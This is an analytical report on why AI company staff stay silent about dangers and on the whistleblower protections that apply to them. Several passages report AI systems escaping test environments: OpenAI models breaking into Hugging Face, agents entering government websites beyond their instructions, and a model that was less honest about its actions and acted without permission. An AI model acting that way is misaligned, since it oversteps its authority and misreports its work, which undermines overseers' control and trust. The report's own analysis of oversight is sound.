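Engineers often have good reason to doubt that raising a risk will change anything. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80% of whom had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, some OpenAI staff warned managers, who decided not to call the police.

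Whether a company acts on a concern seems to depend a lot on how much of the business it threatens. One engineer in the 2023 study found a fault in a simulation used to keep construction cranes safe. Several serious crane accidents had made everybody nervous, and the company quickly investigated and found a data entry error. The same engineer objected to software that rounded off map coordinates and would have wrongly denied some people flood insurance. He suggested adding a "maybe" for houses near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

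Another interviewee worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending. He didn't think he could raise this concern, because the only way to resolve it was to close the company. Staff at a frontier developer probably have a similar range of concerns, from a bug in a safety test, which a tester can expect to be thanked for finding, to the view that the company shouldn't train its next model, which amounts to asking it to give up its main business.

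Some people get results by hiding their real reasons. An ethics worker whom Ali and colleagues call Kate rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offers to help teams make a better product. A researcher worried about surveillance persuaded his managers to drop a system for identifying faces by telling them they didn't have enough staff to build it. These tactics also remove the evidence that anyone saw a danger, so an investigator who later read the files at the researcher's company would find only a decision about staffing.

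Others stop arguing and quietly do the work badly. An engineer who had to write a program to get past spam filters deliberately made a poor one. This may have reduced the spam some people received, but his managers didn't learn why he objected, and the next engineer may have written a better program.

### Launch dates, targets and reorganisations

Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that power lay with product managers, who controlled the schedule and much of the budget. Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. Several interviewees said reviews went much better at the design stage. Late reviews could fail even when nobody was hostile to them. One former employee of a large company said her colleagues liked her suggestions but told her there was no time.

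Companies also judge teams by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and a safeguard rarely improves them. One interviewee had interned at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His team needed evidence strong enough to convince the company that it would lose more money by leaving a harmful product alone than by restricting it. He didn't think he saw any such evidence while he was there. This rule puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to slow down, because a product can be launched without proof that it is safe.

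Frequent reorganisations make it even harder for employees to get a risk addressed through persuasion. An employee who has spent weeks convincing a manager that a danger is real has to start again when that manager moves, and the new manager may never learn of the warning. The same intern had three bosses in three months, and OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team after about a year.

In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig tracked jobs meant to make technology serve human values. Ethics roles, such as AI ethicists and algorithm auditors, fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical work on regulatory compliance grew rapidly. These figures are shares, not totals, and some people may be doing much the same work under a new title. But a person hired to meet a legal requirement has less reason to raise a danger that no law covers.

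### Secrecy and leak investigations

An engineer can't object to something she doesn't know about. Google kept its Chinese search project from nearly all its employees, and even the privacy team learned important details from the press. AI companies have better reasons for secrecy, since a thief who copies a model's weights can use the model without its safeguards. But restricting access also leaves fewer people who might notice a problem. One team might know that a model deceives its testers, while another knows that the company is about to let that model edit important software, without anyone knowing both.

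Dividing responsibility can have a similar effect even where nothing is secret. One player in Widder and colleagues' game thought ethical questions weren't part of his job because a specialist committee dealt with them. Others thought this attitude was a serious problem. When an organisation has a safety team, other employees might assume the team already knows about a risk.

Companies enforce secrecy partly by investigating leaks. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak in 2024 and three safety researchers over another in the autumn of 2026. It may have had good grounds both times, since leaking security details can do real harm. But someone preparing an honest internal complaint does many of the same things as a leaker, such as saving documents, asking for another team's results and comparing notes with colleagues. Google accused Margaret Mitchell of taking confidential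 files after she searched her own work email.

Employees know that their employers can watch them. One of the game's players mentioned the surveillance software on everyone's company laptops, but said she wouldn't have brought it up in front of managers. Outsiders can also meet resistance. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, told Transformer that an AI company, which he didn't name, had sent his group a legal demand to stop campaigning for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems.

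No study appears to have measured whether leak investigations reduce internal reports. A developer with an anonymous hotline could check fairly easily by comparing the number of reports in the six months before and after an investigation. A sharp fall would more likely mean that staff had become more afraid to report concerns than that they had fewer of them.

### Money and rivals

OpenAI's old exit agreements threatened equity that employees had already earned. Even without such a threat, people who lose their jobs usually lose their unvested shares. Transformer points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that anyone dismissed could miss out on lucrative payouts. By August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Someone with a large holding has a reason to stay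 employed until the sale and to avoid delaying anything that might affect the share price.

Wealth can also make people more willing to speak up. Engineers in the 2023 survey said having savings, little debt or no dependants had made it easier to act, and one had inherited enough life insurance money that he no longer needed his salary. An AI researcher who has already sold shares worth millions is in a similar position. Equity therefore probably deters people from speaking up most in the months before it vests or before they can sell it, and much less afterwards. Jacob Coxon, an exception, resigned from Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested.

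Some employees may keep quiet because they are worried about safety. They may believe that a less careful company is close behind, and that a delay at their own company could make the world more dangerous. Samuel Marks of Anthropic gave fear of less responsible competitors as one reason developers carry on. The staff who told Gladstone AI that they would lose their influence if they went public reasoned similarly about their own roles. So did an engineer in the 2023 survey who turned down a contract on ethical grounds and saw the company hire someone else. He thought he might have done more good by accepting the job and doing it badly.

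The argument depends on what the rival would do, which employees have little way of knowing. Events in August 2026 partly support the argument. Axios reports that OpenAI paused some of its model work days after Anthropic insisted its own safeguards were good enough to continue. But OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, so the pause was too short to show what a company loses by slowing down for a year.

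### How a danger comes to look normal

All of these explanations assume that employees recognise a danger and then decide whether to mention it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a different problem when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people aboard. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch because they feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

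*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) argues that the managers who approved the launch believed the risk was acceptable, and rejects what many people had concluded, that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Engineers had first seen damage to the shuttle's O-rings in 1981. They and their managers analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each time a shuttle came back safely, more damage seemed normal, which Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". By January 1986 the engineers were arguing against conclusions that their own company had accepted for years, and their data on cold weather were incomplete. They did speak up, but nearly everyone involved already believed the shuttle could survive the damage.

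The same thing could happen at an AI company. If models break out of their test environments several times and nobody gets hurt, staff may start to treat escapes as routine. So far OpenAI has not behaved quite like NASA, because it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to tighten its controls after its models broke into Hugging Face. But according to David Robinson, the controls failed again soon afterwards, which suggests that the company will have many more chances to get used to such failures.

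### Ten people who could speak up

Whether employees influence each other can affect how likely it is that anyone speaks up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people see a worrying test result. Each has a 40% chance of judging the danger serious and, if so, a 25% chance of speaking up, which makes a 10% chance of doing both. If they all decide independently, the chance that nobody speaks up is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 65%.

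Now suppose they still judge the danger separately, but a shared norm determines whether people speak. A quarter of the time everyone who is worried says so, and the rest of the time nobody does. At least one of the ten is almost certain to be worried, so someone speaks about 25% of the time. On average, one of the ten speaks up in either case. A survey asking employees how likely they are to report a serious danger could therefore produce the same result at both companies, even though someone is much more likely to give a warning at one of them.

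| Who sees the result and how they decide | Chance that someone speaks |
|---|---|
| Twenty people, independently | 88% |
| Ten people, independently | 65% |
| Three people, independently | 27% |
| Ten people with a shared norm about speaking | 25% |
| Ten people with a shared norm and a shared view of the danger | 10% |
| Ten people with a shared norm, one of whom ignores it and always reports a danger she thinks serious | 55% |

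Real companies presumably fall somewhere between independence and a single norm. The row for three people shows how much secrecy can lower the chance that anyone reports a risk, even where staff think for themselves. Challenger, as Vaughan describes it, is closest to the case where people share both a norm and a view of the danger, because most of those involved had come to see the damage as acceptable. A company like that would gain little from hiring more people, and much more from having one person whose job is to report what she finds, whatever her colleagues think of it.

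### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that staff at a frontier developer can raise a danger and have the company act on it. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it dropped the release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. He calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a new model over safety.

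Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue a task without asking permission. It also sometimes used outside tools or services when that might be unsafe. These faults were closely related to the model's strengths. It was better at finishing difficult tasks without help, and NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to weigh its greater persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

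The researchers had several advantages that the ethics staff in the earlier studies lacked. Their job was to look for these faults, so nobody could call them negative for finding some. They could also compare the model with its predecessor on the same kind of test, whereas the intern at the engagement company had to prove that a product would cause harm in the outside world. And OpenAI's safety overview for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had already described an alignment test that can block a model even from internal use. A manager who wants to go ahead after a bad result has to overrule that test, which is harder than ignoring an email.

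OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. It had just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites, and the week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models. Its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been embarrassing that week, whatever the researchers said. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have made the same decision in a quieter month, or judge from a single case how often it overrules its testers.

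Still, the decision suggests that launch dates don't always take priority over objections. It came weeks or even days before the planned release, the stage at which objections are most likely to fail, according to Ali and colleagues. But the method works only for dangers that somebody has already written a test for. An engineer who thinks that the company's security is too weak, or that the tests are too short, can't point to a failed score and still has to persuade a manager.

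## What routes lead from an employee to a regulator, and whom do they protect?

An engineer who fails to persuade a manager can use the company's formal reporting channel or go to an authority. Some company channels have improved since 2025, but outsiders can't tell how well any of them work. Among the leading developers, OpenAI has published a full reporting policy, Anthropic has published a partial one, and the others have published none. Legal protection depends on a person's job, where they work and, in most places, whether the danger they noticed also involved breaking a rule.

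### What companies publish

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. In July 2025, it was still the only frontier developer that had done so, according to a press release from Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German nonprofit that hosts AIWI. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025.

By July 2026, these two were still the only companies with public whistleblower policies among the nine in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Google's public code of conduct forbids retaliation, but the company keeps its detailed policies internal. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders can't access. xAI and the French company Mistral have described protections for people who report concerns but haven't published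 a policy. The institute found no public policy at three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report to a manager, the compliance team or an anonymous hotline, and may go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first.

OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. If someone reports misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns it to a team and normally gives an update within 30 days. A safety concern, such as a gap in testing, gets a review rather than a formal investigation. The compliance team consults experts to establish whether "the right decision makers" have enough information, and can pass the matter to senior leaders or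 a board committee. It tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for this.

That procedure would help if a tester's warning never reached the people in charge. It would have helped less before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because managers did hear the recommendation to call the police and rejected it. A compliance officer could have closed the case after concluding that the right people had made the decision.

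Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic had not published. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Kaplan understood the framework as well as anyone, but a report that Anthropic had broken it might reflect badly on him. Complaints about the officer's behaviour go to Anthropic's president.

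### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute rated each company's policy from zero to ten on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In July 2026, Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI scored 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero.

These scores partly measure how much a company is willing to tell the institute, which gives no points where it has no information. Meta scored only 2.2 in the previous round (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It didn't answer that round's questionnaire but answered the next one, which probably explains much of its improvement. Google scored near the top in both rounds with policies that outsiders can't read.

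Anthropic's scores show why it matters whether a policy is public. In late 2025, before publishing its policy, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it broadly protected staff who went to outsiders when internal channels failed. The institute's question gave regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outsiders. The institute gave Anthropic ten out of ten for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. In the next round, when the institute could read the policy, it gave Anthropic zero on this point. The protection may exist in another, unpublished policy, but employees can't safely rely on a document they haven't seen.

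At least one of the 2026 scores looks wrong. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, which lets investigators question people who report concerns without learning their identities, but OpenAI's policy describes this feature. Changing the zero to a ten would raise OpenAI's average by about 0.3 and put it level with Anthropic, so the order of the top three means very little.

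AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. The policy still had no appeals process and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI also warned that a promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court, because American technology companies can usually dismiss staff at will.

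No frontier developer appears to publish how many reports it receives and what happens to them. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page written before Anthropic published its policy, found that none of six companies did. In the institute's late-2025 ratings, every company scored zero for measuring whether its system worked. Anthropic has informally given METR some information on how much staff use its channel, and has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy. By comparison, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

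The numbers would be hard to interpret, because a company with no reports might have no problems, or it might have staff who don't trust the hotline. AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that many don't know about or understand their company's reporting system. One former insider said that managers were automatically told who had taken the training on that system.

### Inside first or outside first?

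Most people report inside the company first, which can be risky. According to SEC figures cited by AIWI, about three-quarters of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the regulator, but the figures come from different groups, so this is only a rough estimate. A higher risk makes sense, because an employer can't easily punish someone for a confidential tip it doesn't know about.

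Employees also have a legal reason for caution. In Digital Realty, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only inside a company and not to the SEC. AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern. This is sensible advice for the individual, but the company may hear about an urgent problem later as a result.

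### What California protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the most protection to a "covered employee", which it defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous hacking skills, but probably not an engineer who makes training runs cheaper, even if she is the first to notice that a model has tampered with its logs.

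Covered employees can report a danger even if the company has broken no law, but the danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

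A covered employee can also report that the developer has broken SB 53 itself, for example by ignoring its own safety framework, regardless of how large the danger is. Other employees can report such violations too, under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects people who report lawbreaking in any industry. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the law's major success, because many safety problems that staff could not previously report as violations are now violations.

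The value of this protection depends on what companies promise, because an employee can't report a company for breaking a promise it has withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear rules about who decides. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits.

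Under SB 53, staff can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their own manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not to journalists. If the company punishes a covered employee, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. This burden on the company would help employees in disputes over motive where the employer has most of the evidence, such as the one about why OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten colleagues into silence.

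Legislators narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill. One of the changes removed contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the bill's sponsor later said he couldn't recall key details of the last-minute changes. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch argue that the protections look inadequate on paper but that the state could greatly improve them by how it interprets the law. For example, far more people would qualify if the Attorney General read "responsible for addressing risk" to include anyone who writes code for a frontier model, though a court might disagree.

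OpenAI opens its anonymous hotline to all staff, and AIWI suggested that the company might therefore regard all of them as covered employees. But an employer can let everyone use a hotline and still argue in court that a particular engineer wasn't covered.

OpenAI's policy also leaves out some of the law's requirements, including the monthly updates for covered employees who use the anonymous channel. In the policy, OpenAI promises only the 30-day update for misconduct and notice when a safety review ends. OpenAI may send monthly updates anyway, but an employee who reads only the policy wouldn't know she could demand them.

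### A company's duty and an employee's right

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents and allows employees to report certain dangers. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer generally has nothing to report until something has gone wrong, but an employee can give a warning while there is still time to prevent the incident.

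A company may not have to report some serious incidents. One example may be the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody appears to have been hurt. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the behaviour occurs in a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could argue about whether a test of hacking skills is designed to elicit an escape. OpenAI could therefore have had a reasonable case for not reporting the break-in.

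### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The New York law will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Future of Life Institute's list of relevant laws includes sections of the Illinois law that largely match California's. They provide for protection of covered employees who go to the authorities and for an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. The list includes nothing from the RAISE Act, which suggests that the New York law is mainly about companies' duties.

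Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also protects workers in any industry who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if their employer has broken no law. Since 2022 it has covered former employees and many independent contractors too. This older law could therefore give an ordinary engineer or contractor more protection than California's AI statute.

The European Union protects the widest range of people. Its Whistleblower Directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and people who help someone make a report. The EU AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. The European AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches anonymously.

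The directive also protects some people who go to the press. In its policy, OpenAI tells its European staff that this applies when the authorities didn't act in time, when the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or when reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. SB 53 has no similar protection.

But the report has to concern a breach of EU law. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply mainly once a company puts a model on the European market, so poor containment of an unreleased model may not break them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also do most of their research in the United States. An employee in San Francisco can send a tip to the AI Office, but would probably struggle to use a European law against an American employer that dismissed her.

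### Bills in Congress

Senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it would be the first federal whistleblower law specifically for AI employees. They campaign for such laws, but their account of the gap in existing law is fairly easy to check. The federal statute that protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" covers only government employees, and the laws for private companies mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing.

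Grassley's bill would apply the same standard to AI companies, and would cover dangers to national security as well as to public health and safety. It doesn't require 50 casualties, so it would protect an employee who reported a flaw that might kill ten people. It would also bar companies from making staff agree in advance to settle such disputes in private arbitration.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also covers contractors. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a discussion draft dated the same month, includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, along with rules on transparency and outside audits. None of the three proposals appears to have become law.

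AIWI (2026) wants Congress to add several provisions to Grassley's bill. One would let courts order quick relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that a company has retaliated, as California courts can. Without it, an employee might win her case two years after losing her job, which could be too late for someone on a visa. Another would protect public disclosure if other routes have failed or are futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. A third would ban contracts that discourage people from reporting.

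### One warning from four people

Suppose that shortly before the Hugging Face break-in, someone at OpenAI's California offices had told the state's Attorney General that the test environment was too weak to hold the model. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar example to show how uncertain the current protection is. Changing the person's job in the example makes this uncertainty clearer.

A safety tester is a covered employee. Her warning concerns a cyberattack without human oversight and a model that escapes control, both of which are on California's list. It would be harder to show that she had reasonable cause to believe there was a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that a break-in at one company would cost far less, and she could answer that a model able to get into one company's systems could get into a hospital's. It shouldn't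 matter that the actual incident did much less harm, because the legal test is what she had reason to believe when she spoke. If OpenAI had also failed to follow the containment measures in its framework, she wouldn't need to argue about scale.

An engineer with no safety duties might know as much as the tester about the weak environment, perhaps because he built it. He is protected if he reasonably believes that OpenAI has broken the law, including by violating its own framework. If he knows only that the environment is dangerous, California law probably doesn't protect him for reporting it, though it could protect the tester for giving the same warning.

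A contractor hired to write hacking tests has less legal protection than an employee, because legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections and the general law is written for employees. She could argue in court that she was an employee, but that would be a heavy burden for someone whose contract is about to end. OpenAI promises in its policy not to retaliate against contractors, but tells them to take a concern to their own employer first unless it involves OpenAI staff or is an emergency.

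Most of the people who have publicly criticised OpenAI by name were former employees. The company could still threaten to enforce a former employee's confidentiality agreement. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop a covered employee from reporting, but it doesn't state whether former employees are covered. In the 2025 questionnaire, OpenAI listed current employees and contractors among the people its policy protects from retaliation, but not former employees.

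| Who warns the official | California: the company broke its framework | California: dangerous but legal | EU: works there, and the company broke the AI Act | Grassley's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tester | Protected | Protected if the risk is catastrophic | Protected | Protected |
| Engineer without safety duties | Protected | Probably not | Protected | Protected |
| Contractor | Probably not | Probably not | Protected | Protected in the defence-bill version |
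| Former employee | Unclear | Unclear | Protected | Depends on the final definition |

From 2027, a safety tester in Illinois should have roughly the same protection as one in California. An engineer or contractor in New York could rely on the state's Labor Law if the danger was specific and substantial enough.

None of these protections would have guaranteed that anyone stopped the test. SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue for a penalty, but gives no official the power to halt an experiment. The federal government can sometimes act faster, as it did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. But that model was already available to customers, and it isn't obvious that the same power would cover a test inside a company's own data centre.

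### Trade secrets

OpenAI (2026) distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements forbid except in legally protected disclosures. It cites the technology's importance for national security. This worry is reasonable because a detailed description of how a model could escape its test environment would also help an attacker.

The worry applies mostly to publication. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports with other parts of government. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person who reports a danger that breaks no law may again be unprotected.

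An employee can reduce the risk by not taking documents. OpenAI's policy treats removing documents from its systems as theft unless the law protects the removal, and few engineers could say exactly when it does. A tester who remembers the date of a test and the name of the log can give both to the Attorney General, who can then ask the company for the file. This works less well if the company deletes its logs after a month.

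### Mistaken reports

SB 53 can protect an employee whose report turns out to be wrong, but the standard depends on where she reports. To use the anonymous internal channel, she needs only a good-faith, or honest, belief. To report to the Attorney General, she needs "reasonable cause", so the facts she knows must also support the belief. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented the Right to Warn signatories, thinks good faith would be simpler for employees, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*.

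Blake Lemoine's claim that Google's chatbot LaMDA had feelings shows how the two standards differ. He seems to have been sincere, so he would probably have met a good-faith standard, but Google could have argued that the transcripts gave him no reasonable cause to believe this. The stricter standard filters out claims like his, but it could also deter a tester who has seen only part of the evidence and can't be sure a judge will find it enough.

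A mistaken confidential tip to a regulator does limited harm. If an office received 200 tips a year and spent an average of ten hours on each, it would need about one full-time official to assess them. Most of the work would come from the few tips that led to a full investigation, and someone would have checked those first. A mistaken public accusation is much harder to undo, which is a good reason to let people go to an official with weaker evidence than they would need for the press.

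### Would rewards help?

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and copying the SEC's formula would do little to persuade employees with valuable equity. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated his vested equity at about $1.7 million. The reward would be even less persuasive to a senior researcher with more shares, but it could matter a lot to a contractor who labels data for an hourly wage.

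Rewards could also encourage weak tips, or tempt people to delay reporting a violation until it would bring a larger fine. Someone who reported a danger that broke no law would get no reward, because there would be no fine to share. A fund that paid for lawyers and lost wages would avoid most of these problems, because people could use it whether or not the state collected a fine. AIWI already runs a small fund of this kind, which gives grants for AI whistleblowers' legal defence.

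### Could an official use the tip?

Lawyers in the California Attorney General's office could readily handle a report that OpenAI had promised ten days of testing and done four. A report that a test environment is too weak is much harder to judge, and requires someone who knows how such environments fail. Grassley's bill would encourage more reports of the second kind, because it would protect people who describe dangers as well as violations. Agencies would therefore need more technical staff for the bill to work well.

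SB 53 partly allows for this by letting the Attorney General pass employees' reports to the federal government, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has people who test frontier models. The law doesn't require anyone to pass the reports on, and it sets no deadline for replying to the employee. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from companies, but it only "may" review those from the public. Beri and Baker wrote their study of past cases with a dedicated AI whistleblower office in mind, and such an office could employ both lawyers and engineers.

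No authority appears to have published how many such tips it has received, so it's impossible to say how well any has handled them so far. The California Attorney General's yearly summaries, due from 2027, will cover only the employee reports that the office has reviewed, and the law doesn't require it to count the rest.
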